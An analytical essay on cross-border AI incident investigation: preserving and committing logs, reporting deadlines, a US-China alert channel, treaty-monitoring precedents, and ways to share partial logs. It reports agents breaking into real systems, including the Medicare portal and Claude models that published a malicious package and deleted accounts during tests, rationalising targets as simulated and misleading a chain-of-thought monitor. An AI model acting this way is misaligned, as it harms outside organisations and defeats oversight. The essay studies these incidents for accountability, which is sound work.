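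The Medicare breach shows how long operators may have to keep AI logs. The agent got in on 18 June, and OpenAI found out in mid-August. An operator that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost them about four weeks earlier. The EU's AI Act sets a six-month minimum for high-risk systems, which would have preserved the logs until 18 December. China's Cybersecurity Law sets the same minimum for network operators' network logs, so a common minimum would require little change from either side. It would have to apply to affected parties too, since the Australian agency needed its own June logs in September.

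A freeze suspends the deletion of records when something may have gone wrong. American courts expect a company to preserve evidence once it reasonably anticipates a lawsuit, even if it believes it did nothing wrong. AI operators need a similarly low threshold. They should freeze their records when a monitor raises a serious alert, when an outsider sends them a credential or address that matches their own logs, or when they read about an intrusion that their agents could have carried out. A rival government's formal request should also be enough, because relevant records may be deleted while the operator investigates whether the request is justified.

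Freezing records should not require anyone to stop the agent. On 27 June OpenAI's staff decided that a test run could continue although its agents were using an internal store as a message board. They could have let the run continue and still preserved all the records. Responders who do intervene should copy a machine's memory before restarting it, because its contents are lost when the power goes off. If there is no time for this, as when an agent is deleting a hospital's database, they should record what they changed.

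False alarms will be common, but a freeze that expires automatically only takes up storage. A laboratory could keep the frozen records for 90 days and renew the freeze if the inquiry is still open. Longer periods are reasonable once an incident is confirmed. Companies that follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) must keep their documentation of serious incidents for at least five years.

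### A commitment before anyone knows the facts

A frozen record stays with the operator, who may want to edit it. The operator should therefore compute a hash of everything it has frozen and give the hash to a neutral party within an hour or so. The hash does not by itself reveal the contents, and the operator admits nothing by sharing it.

Timing matters because the operator does not know at first which edits would go undetected. An hour after the alarm, the laboratory has probably not read its transcripts and does not know which passages the ministry could contradict. If it edits now, it may remove something harmless and leave the damaging part, or write an account that conflicts with a carrier's log it has never seen. A month later it will know all this and could edit much more safely, unless the neutral party already holds the hash, which would reveal any change.

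The hospital should commit at the same time, before it sees the laboratory's evidence. Routine commitments to ordinary logs help, but they may not cover staff messages, alerts and copies of memory, which responders collect only after an alarm.

An unscheduled commitment reveals that an alarm has gone off, which might interest a rival intelligence service. A laboratory can hide this by sending a hash every hour, whether or not anything has happened. A dishonest laboratory can ignore an alarm, edit its records, and claim the alarm came later. Only an earlier commitment to the alert log would expose this.

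### What the law requires, and whom it requires operators to tell

Most reporting laws require an operator to inform its own regulator. In the table, only the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires anyone to inform an affected foreign state.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National authority where the incident occurred |
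| EU code of practice | Serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident, such as loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, the police or another suitable authority |
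| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | State office in the Department of Financial Services |
| China, cybersecurity incident measures (2025) | Larger incidents, for example a leak of over a million people's data | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most other network operators | Sector regulator and police; provincial cyberspace office |
| 1986 nuclear convention | Accident that may release significant radioactivity across a border | "Forthwith" | States that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the agency itself |

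Illinois has passed a law similar to California's and New York's, which takes effect at the start of 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The law will also require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). A reporting deadline does little if a company overlooks an incident or keeps quiet about it, but an outside auditor might find the incident.

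China's deadlines are by far the shortest, but they cover cybersecurity incidents in general and apply to whoever runs the affected network in China. An operator that cannot yet identify the cause may report the basic facts first and add the rest later. Beijing would learn quickly of an incident at a Chinese hospital, but the rules would not require a Chinese laboratory to warn a hospital abroad.

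Governments wrote the nuclear convention in the months after Chornobyl. The reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Under the convention, a state must report the accident's time, place and nature at once, and add the cause and likely development as it learns them. States need not report accidents with nuclear weapons, and a similar agreement on AI would probably make the same exception for military agents.

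### The Medicare breach

According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), the OpenAI model had been researching the cost of Australian public health care. The portal was a public service for downloading statistics. The model found a way to run instructions on the portal's server without a private account or password. The dates below come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws on news reports and OpenAI's account.

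| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| Mid-August | OpenAI finds the activity while reviewing old runs after the Hugging Face breach | About 58 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 84 |
| 11 September | Somebody at the agency reads the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity authority | 89 |
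| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details | 96 |

Two days later, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). But OpenAI's decision to wait accounts for only about 26 of the 96 days. As far as its account shows, OpenAI did not know about the breach for the first eight weeks. The last 12 days passed in Australia, where staff checked the public inbox once a day and agencies passed the message on slowly. Emails and texts also revealed delays in Canberra (Information Age, 2026, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*).

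The legal deadlines would have done little for Australia, since even a punctual report would have gone to authorities in the EU, California or New York. If OpenAI became aware on 15 August, New York's 72 hours would have ended on 18 August, the EU code's five days for a cybersecurity breach on 20 August, and California's 15 days on 30 August. OpenAI's email came after all three dates. However, New York's law was not yet in force, and California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. The EU code might apply, but lawyers could argue over whether the breach was serious enough and whether the code covers a research model's activity in Australia.

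A duty modelled on the nuclear convention would have worked better from mid-August on, because OpenAI or the American government would have had to tell Australia at once. It would not have helped in June, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the incident. All the AI deadlines with a clear starting point run from awareness or discovery, so a company that monitors its agents poorly gets more time than one that monitors them well. A law could correct this by also requiring companies to search old logs at fixed intervals.

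By the time the governments and OpenAI were talking, they disagreed about what the agent had done. OpenAI reported that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Albanese said it had also written files to an internal server. Novaknown noted that this claim was still under forensic investigation and did not appear in OpenAI's published account. Neither side had found evidence of access to patients' records. Early commitments to both sides' June logs would have made the disagreement easier to settle.

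### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Australia and the United States are allies, and Australian officials could telephone OpenAI. China and the United States can assume much less goodwill, so they are building a channel for AI incidents.

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent described the proposal as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty, and that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the talks. China had not yet answered.

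The answer came within a week, during President Xi's visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as saying the two governments had agreed "to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. China's State Council used almost the same words but wrote "AI incidents". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the American term. A channel for "superintelligence" could exclude an ordinary agent that gets into a hospital's computers, though the difference in wording may be only a matter of taste.

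On 10 November Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing models before release, and again described a direct channel for serious incidents. He wanted the wider talks to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) noted that he gave no starting date and did not explain how either side would handle an alert.

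Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent afterwards presented an agreement to involve humans in military decisions as a major achievement of the trip. That agreement does not specify who would answer a call about a runaway agent.

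The public statements do not define an incident, name the offices that would send and receive messages, or set a deadline. They do not commit either government to answer a message or to include evidence when it sends one. A government can pass on only what it knows, and the statements do not require laboratories to report incidents to it.

Earlier channels failed even when people knew whom to call. Karson and Koh recall in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan in 2001. The two militaries also have a Defense Telephone Link, but a call requires 48 hours' notice. In the hospital case, if the ministry requested a call when the database failed, the link would open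 about 39 hours after the nine-hour outage ended. China left the link unused when House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022 and during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023.

Before the September agreement, Karson and Koh of the research institute IAPS proposed a voluntary channel between civilian agencies, such as the US State Department and China's Foreign Ministry, each with technical experts at hand. The two sides would use it regularly for small matters so that it still works in a crisis. They would share facts about malfunctions, stolen models and unintended effects abroad, and use other channels for attribution and clearly hostile acts by states.

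Keeping accusations out of the channel should make it easier to maintain. But a ministry whose hospital has just lost its database doesn't yet know whether the cause was an accident or an attack. If it has to decide before it calls, it may use the wrong channel or not call at all. The rules should therefore let a government report the damage without stating the cause.

### Early notice or full notice

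OpenAI said it had wanted to give the Australian agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. One reason to wait is that early accounts often need correcting, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's did, and a rival can exploit each correction. Recipients may also start to ignore a laboratory that reports every suspicion. And if a human attacker was responsible for the incident, a leaked warning could prompt them to delete evidence.

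In the Medicare case, however, waiting achieved very little. The five-paragraph email that finally arrived described how the model got in and named a web page and a report, details OpenAI may well have had in August. Until it came, Australia could not check its servers, repair the weakness or protect logs nearing deletion. The same delay would harm a hospital more, because its staff might restore a damaged database onto a machine that an agent still controlled.

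An operator can avoid most early errors by leaving out what it does not know. Its first notice needs the time window, the addresses of the systems involved, hashes of any credentials the agent used, a telephone number, and the commitment to its frozen records, with each item marked as confirmed or unconfirmed. This is enough for the affected party to search its logs and freeze them. The notice should leave out motive and blame because a mistaken accusation could bring sanctions, which are more serious than the day someone might waste on a wrong address.

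The EU's NIS2 directive on network security staggers incident reports for companies in important sectors. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and state whether it could affect other countries. They must then send a first assessment within 72 hours of learning of the incident, and a final report within a month of that assessment. Rivals could adopt the same intervals, provided they agree that an early warning is not an admission of fault and that a party may correct it without penalty. Without that assurance, a laboratory's lawyers would probably hold back the warning until they were sure of everything in it.

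The notice must also reach somebody who can act on it. In January 1995, Norway launched a research rocket after notifying Russia weeks in advance, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews. They took the rocket for a possible American missile, and the alert reached President Yeltsin. An AI channel needs staff on duty around the clock at both ends, and a rule that the recipient confirms within an hour that a named person has read the message.

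## Who may see the data, and how are secrets protected?

An early warning contains few facts, so it exposes little. But after receiving one, the health ministry in the hospital case will want the laboratory's transcripts, the laboratory will want the hospital's logs, and each may refuse the other. Members of the test-ban treaty have equal rights to the monitoring data but have still quarrelled over stations that stopped sending it. Outside scientists and the owners of isotope factories have also had difficulties over access.

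### The silent stations after Nyonoksa

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a Russian military test site near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed five employees of the state nuclear company, Rosatom. An American official thought a nuclear-powered cruise missile had probably failed in a test. *Russia says it doesn't have to share data on nuclear blast* (Finnegan, 2019) reported that two Russian radionuclide stations stopped sending data to Vienna on 10 August and two more on 13 August. *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reported that only two of the country's seven stations were still sending data by 13 August, which would mean five had stopped, not four. The two stations closest to the site went offline just before any particles were likely to reach them, according to *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (The Moscow Times,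 2019).

The CTBTO accused nobody and passed on the Russian operators' explanation, "communication and network issues". Its head, Lassina Zerbo, announced on 20 August that two stations were sending data again and filling in some of what was missing. The same day, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that handing over the data was "entirely voluntary for any country" and that the CTBTO's mandate did not cover weapons development. A CTBTO spokesperson agreed that sharing was "not binding", partly because the treaty is not in force.

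Chance is a poor explanation for the stations' silence. Pollack (2019), in *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures*, reports a colleague's calculation that five stations were extraordinarily unlikely to fail independently within days of each other. As a rough illustration, if each of the seven stations independently had a 2 percent chance of failing in any given week, the chance of at least five failing in the same week would be about 1 in 15 million. The calculation does not exclude a shared fault, such as a broken network link, but that would more likely silence the stations at the same time than three days apart.

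Russia may have been protecting secrets about the missile's engine, not about nuclear testing. Pollack suggests that the mix of isotopes could have helped outsiders understand the engine. Russia's weather service later named four isotopes it had found in a nearby city, which confirmed that nuclear fission had occurred but revealed little else. A laboratory could face the same problem if the log needed to explain how a hospital lost its database also contained details of an unrelated military project.

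An analyst told DW that the stations had probably kept recording without passing on the results. If so, Russian officials could have studied the data before deciding what to send. A laboratory that holds back its logs for two weeks has the same opportunity, unless witnesses already have their hashes. If they do, late records are almost as useful as prompt ones, and rivals can tolerate some delay.

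### The gap in China's data

No Chinese station was connected to Vienna before 2013, according to CTBTO's *Chinese monitoring stations now sending data* (2014). China began sending data as part of the testing that leads to a station's certification. The data flow stopped in 2018 and resumed in August 2019.

In April 2020 the U.S. Department of State's *Executive Summary of Findings on Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control* (2020) accused China of "frequently blocking the flow of data" and listed this among its concerns about the Lop Nur test site. *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges* (Kimball, 2020) quotes the CTBTO's explanation that transmission stopped once the stations had been tested and certified, and resumed at all five certified stations after the CTBTO and the Chinese operators agreed contracts for the next stage. China's foreign ministry replied to the American charges by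 citing its commitment to the testing moratorium and its contributions to the CTBTO, but the reply, as Kimball quotes it, did not mention the gap in transmission.

The full American report, published that June, acknowledged "other, more plausible explanations" for the missing data but could not rule out a forbidden test, according to The Washington Times (2020). A later edition dropped the charge, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. In February 2026, PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) mentioned it again as possible background to the accusation over Lop Nur. But the gap in the data cannot have hidden the tremors of 22 June 2020, because by the CTBTO's account the stations had been sending data again for ten months.

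So a contract dispute was used to support an accusation long after the data had returned. Rivals who share AI logs should agree that during any interruption in sharing, the recorder's owner will keep it running, explain the interruption within a day, and send the missing records later.

### What scientists may do with the recordings

Researchers outside government can use IMS data for free, but only under contract. CTBTO's *vDec* sets out the terms. The CTBTO must approve the project, and both the researchers and their organisation must sign a confidentiality contract. No more than three named people may request data, and the CTBTO must know their nationalities. The researchers receive only the data the study needs, and they may publish their results but not the raw recordings.

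The underlying policy, the CTBTO's *Procedures for Access to IMS Data and IDC Products by Contractors* (2022), excludes bulletins that incorporate event screening and products made for specific verification cases. Researchers must also submit each publication to the CTBTO in advance, and may publish if it raises no objection within five working days.

A university seismologist who doubts a government's claim about a tremor may therefore have to rely on stations that publish their recordings. Since 2014, Australia, Britain and the United States have made the data from the hydroacoustic stations on their territory freely available, which the rules don't require.

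Independent experts matter most to countries that have no stake in a dispute and few specialists of their own. An agreement on AI incidents should name some of these experts in advance and let them publish any disagreement with either side after a short check for secrets.

### The isotope factories

Some of the information that would help monitors belongs to companies. Medical-isotope factories release xenon that can resemble a bomb's, and worldwide they release roughly ten times as much of it as all nuclear power stations, according to *STAX Project* (Auer, Hellman and Rizescu, 2021). Monitors could explain many false alarms if they knew when each factory had released gas.

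*Medical isotope production, research reactors and their contribution to the global xenon* (Hoffman and Berg, 2018) shows that operators' emissions data can help people monitoring for nuclear explosions, but can also reveal commercial information. The operators of a Canadian site and a Belgian factory supplied their data. Gas from the Canadian research reactor often resembled gas from a nuclear explosion, even when the site made no isotopes, so monitors need information from operators as well as isotope ratios. In a month when the Canadian site made no isotopes, the Belgian factory's emissions were about 10 percent higher, and the researchers inferred that it had raised production to fill the gap. A competitor or a customer negotiating a price could make the same inference.

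The companies have gradually begun to share their data. CTBTO's *Breakthrough in mitigating radioxenon emissions* describes a pledge in which producers promised to "explore means" of doing so. By the time of the workshop summarised in CTBTO's *WOSMIP V* (2015), several were sharing data provisionally, while the CTBTO was still working with them on confidentiality. A project called STAX then began installing detectors in factory chimneys. The detectors send readings confidentially to a central database, according to World Nuclear News' *Isotope producers in atmospheric monitoring initiative*. Auer and colleagues report that factory operators can delay the data while they review them, and that each factory's data need separate approval. By 2025 the project had run for seven years and was sharing data with national data centres, according to Metz's *Source Term Analysis of Xenon (STAX)* (2025).

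No one was accusing these factories, so a delay did little harm. AI laboratories might accept similar terms for routine data, such as how often their test agents contact outside servers by mistake. Investigators would need those figures to judge whether a suspicious connection was unusual.

### Managed access

Arms inspectors have to enter places that contain secrets unrelated to their inspection. Managed access is a set of rules that lets the host protect those secrets while the inspectors do their work. Under the test-ban treaty, the host may cover sensitive equipment, limit radiation measurements to those relevant to a nuclear explosion, and close off areas of up to 4 square kilometres each and 50 square kilometres in total. If it takes any of these measures, it must try to show its compliance in some other way.

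The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host remove papers, log off computers and restrict the analysis of a sample to whether it contains listed chemicals. The host can also ask inspectors to visit only a certain number of buildings, but the inspectors choose which ones, so the host cannot simply steer them to buildings where there is nothing to find.

Another approach is to limit what the instrument can record. The Open Skies Treaty lets members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. Bucknall and colleagues note that the observed country may inspect the aircraft before the flight to confirm that it carries only sensors of the agreed type and resolution. The observed country may also supply its own aircraft.

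These rules all have equivalents for logs. The laboratory can black out passages, the ministry can choose which runs to examine, and both can approve the software that searches the records. But while an inspector leaves a building with notes, memories and perhaps a few samples, a government that obtains a copy of a log can search it for decades, using tools developed later.

### Coe and Vaynman's trade-off

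The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is so rare because the access a state needs to judge whether its rival is complying may also reveal weaknesses that the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. The two sides can agree only if some level of access would reassure one without endangering the other.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the argument to limits on AI training and gives an example from early 1963. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Inspections offered reassurance but also opportunities for spying. The two sides also disagreed about other things, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

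The trade-off is worst where permitted and forbidden activities happen in the same building. Daley cites work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that contrasts missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. An agent's transcript is more like a fermenter, because the evidence and the secrets are often in the same paragraph.

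| In the log | What a rival could gain | Does the inquiry need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Users' requests and files | Private information about people and companies | Seldom, if the agent was in an internal test |
| Standing instructions and surrounding software | The design of the laboratory's agents | In part, to look for a fault in the system |
| Chain of thought | Examples for training a competing model | Yes, to explain the action |
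| Attack commands and their results | Software flaws that nobody has repaired | Yes, to confirm what the agent did |
| Task descriptions | Work for the military or intelligence services | Yes, to tell an order from an accident |
| Numbers and times of runs | The pace and scale of the laboratory's research | Only for the runs in question |

Even a small amount of chain of thought is valuable. In 2025 researchers made an open model much better at mathematics by training it on about 1,000 worked examples of reasoning. The outside reviewers of the July breach had about 1,300 long transcripts, mostly about breaking into software, which may be the skill a rival wants.

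Software flaws are easier to handle because they become less useful to an attacker once the software's maker repairs them. A laboratory could redact a flaw for 90 days, a common interval in the security industry, and then reveal it. Military work, however, may stay secret for decades. Webb reports that after Nyonoksa, Russia told the International Atomic Energy Agency that the convention on nuclear accidents did not apply, because the facility was not for peaceful use.

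Daley's reference case is an agreement to monitor large training runs for years, so small disclosures would add up. An incident inquiry usually covers only a few days, and some parts of it require less exposure than others. For example, Hugging Face and OpenAI linked their investigations in July by comparing a few identifiers. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off is therefore a minor obstacle to finding out which laboratory's agent entered a network, but a serious obstacle to finding out why the agent did so.

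Disputes over access to data can get worse as an inquiry goes on. Daley describes a cycle in which one side restricts its data for fear of spying, which raises doubts that lead the other side to demand more. Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means that the monitoring system should separate the answer inspectors need from all other information, and let the inspected party check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Daley considers it unproven that this would work against a hostile state.

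### Ways to show only part of a log

Parties to an inquiry have at least five ways to limit what the other side sees, and they can use several on the same log.

| Method | What the other side receives | Whom it has to trust | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers of disclosure | More detail at each agreed stage | Whoever decides when the next stage begins | Ready, with the xenon project as a precedent |
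| Redaction with commitments | The log, with hashes in place of some passages | The operator's reason for each blackout | Ready, if operators hash passages separately from the start |
| Neutral reading room | The reviewers' findings, but no copies | The reviewers and the country that hosts them | Ready, though slow |
| Sealed hardware | The output of a program both sides approved | The chip's maker and whoever guards the machine | Pilot projects |
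| Cryptographic queries | The answer to one agreed question | The accuracy of the records searched | Ready for matching lists, too slow for judging long transcripts |

Tiered access works best if the parties agree beforehand on the conditions for each stage, so that each request for more data doesn't start a new negotiation. For example, a confirmed match between two logs could entitle the ministry to a redacted transcript of that one run.

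In a redaction backed by commitments, the laboratory's software divides a transcript into passages while the agent is running and makes each passage an entry in a hash tree, whose root goes to witnesses. Suppose a transcript has 2,000 passages and the laboratory blacks out 40. The ministry receives the other 1,960, the random data used in hashing them, and 40 hashes totalling 1,280 bytes. It then recomputes the root, which will match only if every passage is unaltered and in its original place. If the laboratory later agrees to reveal one of the 40, it has to produce the original text. The ministry could not check a redacted transcript against a single hash of the whole, because it would need the full text.

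A reading room relies on people instead. A few reviewers whom both sides accept read the full record in a neutral country, on computers with no outside connection, and the laboratory checks their report for secrets before it leaves the room. In a similar arrangement, security-cleared British staff examined the source code of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, from 2010 at a centre in Banbury that Huawei paid for. In 2018 the centre's overseers could give only limited assurance, partly because the staff could not confirm that British networks were running the code they had read. Reviewers of an AI transcript would have the same problem unless they could check it against witnesses' hashes and re-run part of the work.

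Sealed hardware would replace the reviewers with a program. Both sides inspect its code and then send it their encrypted logs. The chip proves which program it is running, and the program decrypts the logs, compares them and releases only the agreed answer. The method has a precedent in nuclear disarmament. From 1996 to 2002, American and Russian specialists and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on instruments that would measure a closed container and show only a green or red light for each agreed property, such as whether it held weapons-grade plutonium. The weakness of sealed hardware is the chip, as with hardware attestation. Buying several ordinary computers, picking one at random and destroying it afterwards would reduce the risk.

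The program could include a language model that reads a transcript and reports whether anyone ordered the intrusion. But an agent or an attacker may have written text in the transcript that misleads the model, so its answer would also be disputed evidence.

Cryptographic queries remove the need for a trusted machine. One type compares two lists and reveals only the entries that appear on both. In 2019 Google released a tool that used this method to check people's passwords against stolen ones without learning the passwords. Plain hashes would work for long random keys but not for network addresses, because the most common format has only about 4.3 billion possible addresses. An ordinary computer can hash them all within minutes and see which ones match.

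To prevent this, each side scrambles its entries with a secret number. Suppose both lists contain an address that the agreed method turns into the number 2. The laboratory's secret is 3 and the ministry's is 5, and both keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. The laboratory computes 2³ and sends 8. The ministry computes 2⁵, which is 32, and sends the remainder, 9. Each then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret. The ministry computes 8⁵ and the laboratory computes 9³, and both get a remainder of 16, which shows that the address is on both lists. With numbers hundreds of digits long, neither side can work backwards to the entries that did not match.

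Zero-knowledge proofs can also show that a statement about hidden data is true, for example that no line in a committed log contains a certain address. They are practical for simple statements about moderately large logs. Daley points out that these proofs can limit what is revealed, but using them doesn't determine how much remaining risk a government should accept or who should judge ambiguous evidence.

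### One question, worked through

Suppose the ministry asks whether a particular model contacted the hospital's server between 02:00 and 03:00 UTC. The parties first have to define the terms. "Contacted" could mean that any tool used by an agent running on the model opened a connection to the server's address. The question should specify the model's exact version and also cover the laboratory's other models, because a truthful "no" about one model does not rule out the others. Clock errors of a few seconds do not matter here, since the database failed well within the hour.

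The laboratory can easily prove a "yes" by revealing one line of its log, which gives the time, run number and address, along with the few hashes that link the line to the root it gave witnesses that night.

Proving that a model did not contact an address takes more preparation, because the log has no line to reveal. The laboratory can build a separate hash tree for each model and hour, in which every possible address has a fixed place that stays empty unless the model contacted that address. The tree has 4.3 billion places, and halving that number 32 times leaves one, so the proof consists of 32 hashes, or 1,024 bytes. The ministry recomputes the root from these hashes to confirm that the hospital's place is empty. It learns almost nothing about the other addresses, provided the system scrambles their order. The software does not have to store billions of empty places, because it can calculate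 their hashes when it needs them.

The proof shows only that the committed record contains no such connection. A reviewer in the reading room should therefore check that the tree includes every connection in the laboratory's log. The ministry should also ask the same question of whoever runs the neutral recorder at the network edge.

Even an honest "no" can mislead, because an attack may pass through an outside machine. In July OpenAI's agents worked from an outside code sandbox, so asking only about direct connections could have missed much of the intrusion. The ministry's next step would be a private comparison of the addresses in the hospital's and laboratory's logs. A relay machine should appear in the hospital's log as the source of the attack and in the laboratory's log as a destination. If an address matches, the parties can check the times and amounts of data. A match on a popular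 cloud service would prove little, since thousands of other customers use it.

The ministry could also abuse the system by asking about servers that interest its intelligence service. Each answer reveals at most one yes or no, but 20 well-chosen questions can pick out one possibility among a million. Daley wants designers to test how much information repeated queries leak. A simple safeguard would be to allow questions only about addresses in the hospital's own log, as committed before the inquiry began. The ministry could still plant addresses in that log in advance, so the parties should also limit the number of questions.

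### When the operator blacks out the decisive passage

Every method that protects secrets also lets a guilty operator hide evidence. Of the 40 passages the laboratory blacked out, 39 might contain passwords and design details, and one might contain an order to attack the hospital. The hashes would prove that the laboratory had not altered the order, but nobody outside the laboratory could read it.

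The ministry can still see where the blacked-out passages fall, however. Three of them are in the minutes before the deletion, and it can ask a neutral reviewer to open those. A reviewer who opened ten of the 40 at random would have only a 25 percent chance of finding the order. The accuser should therefore make the choice, as inspectors do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The reviewer should also read the instructions that started the run, wherever they appear.

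The laboratory may object that some passages are too secret even for the reviewer. American criminal courts face a similar problem when a defendant needs classified evidence. Under a 1980 law, a judge may let prosecutors replace the evidence with a summary or an admission of the relevant facts, if the defendant can still mount about as good a defence. If no substitute is good enough and the government still refuses to disclose the evidence, the judge can dismiss the charges.

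An inquiry could adopt the same principle. The laboratory might offer a summary such as "the instructions named three test servers and no hospital", and a reviewer who had read the original instructions would confirm that the summary was fair. If the laboratory refused to let anyone read the original, it could not use its own account of the instructions as evidence that the intrusion was an accident. The inquiry would record the refusal in its finding and leave the point open.

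Treating every refusal as proof of guilt would punish honest operators with real secrets, although it would be simpler. Russia's silence after the Nyonoksa explosion was suspicious and probably deliberate, but the explosion was not a nuclear test. The rule must also apply to the hospital. It may black out patients' names, but it should let a reviewer confirm that the hidden lines do not record a botched software update.

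## How can investigators settle why the system acted as it did?

Even if a neutral reviewer opens the hidden passages in the hospital case and finds no order to attack, the two sides still have to decide whether the agent honestly mistook the hospital for part of the test or ignored good evidence that it was real. In 2026 Anthropic had to choose between two such explanations of its own models' behaviour, and it changed its mind within six weeks.

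### Two readings of the same break-ins

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the test environment. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August.

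| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software; 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target; in the most aggressive run, it copied user records and deleted an account | In that run, the company's server stopped responding |
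| An internal research model | Broke into a stranger's system after its own target shut down | The model recognised a real company's name and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered a stranger's system after accidentally disabling its own target, and read one person's private information | The model reached its limit on text |

In July Anthropic judged the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around the model. Claude had repeatedly written that its targets were simulated, and Anthropic accepted this as what the model believed.

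A month later the company was less sure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies two faults in the models' behaviour, motivated reasoning and recklessness, but leaves open whether the models knowingly disregarded signs that the systems were real. On 9 September Anthropic published a full assessment of the incidents and called the behaviour misaligned, meaning that the models had acted badly and the test set-up was only part of the problem. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

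Anthropic had the transcripts, the weights and the staff who trained the models, but it still misread the evidence at first. It changed its mind mainly because of experiments on transcripts it already had in July.

### Reading the chain of thought

Mythos 5's run contained 1,881 actions. At action 81, the model wrote that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". Before the next action, it noted that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable, then concluded that the internet was probably simulated. In the reasoning that Anthropic classified, the model treated 72 percent of tool results as part of a simulation, did not address the question for 27 percent, and clearly took about 1 percent as real.

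Reading the transcript is the easiest method for rivals to share, because anyone who has the transcript can do it. But what a model writes can mislead the reader. Anthropic tested an automated monitor, itself a Claude model, that looks for sabotage and reckless behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the chain of thought, but about 50 percent when researchers removed the chain of thought and left the prompts, tool calls and results.

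Human reviewers could be misled in the same way, so some should judge an agent's actions before they see its reasoning. Others should read everything from the start, since the same monitor would have caught the research model only because that model wrote about the harm it had caused.

### Fresh copies and follow-up questions

To find out whether the evidence had been unclear, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident, one at a time and without its context. The copies judged that 79 percent of the results probably came from real systems, compared with 1 percent in the original reasoning. Anthropic ran the same test on the stretch in which the research model was checking whether its internet was real. The copies judged 66 percent of that evidence to be real, compared with 31 percent in the original reasoning.

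Anthropic concluded that the context had biased both models. But part of the gap between the agent and the copies may be reasonable. Only the agent had read in its prompt that there was no internet access, so it had more reason to expect a simulation. Investigators could measure the prompt's effect by running the test with and without the original prompt.

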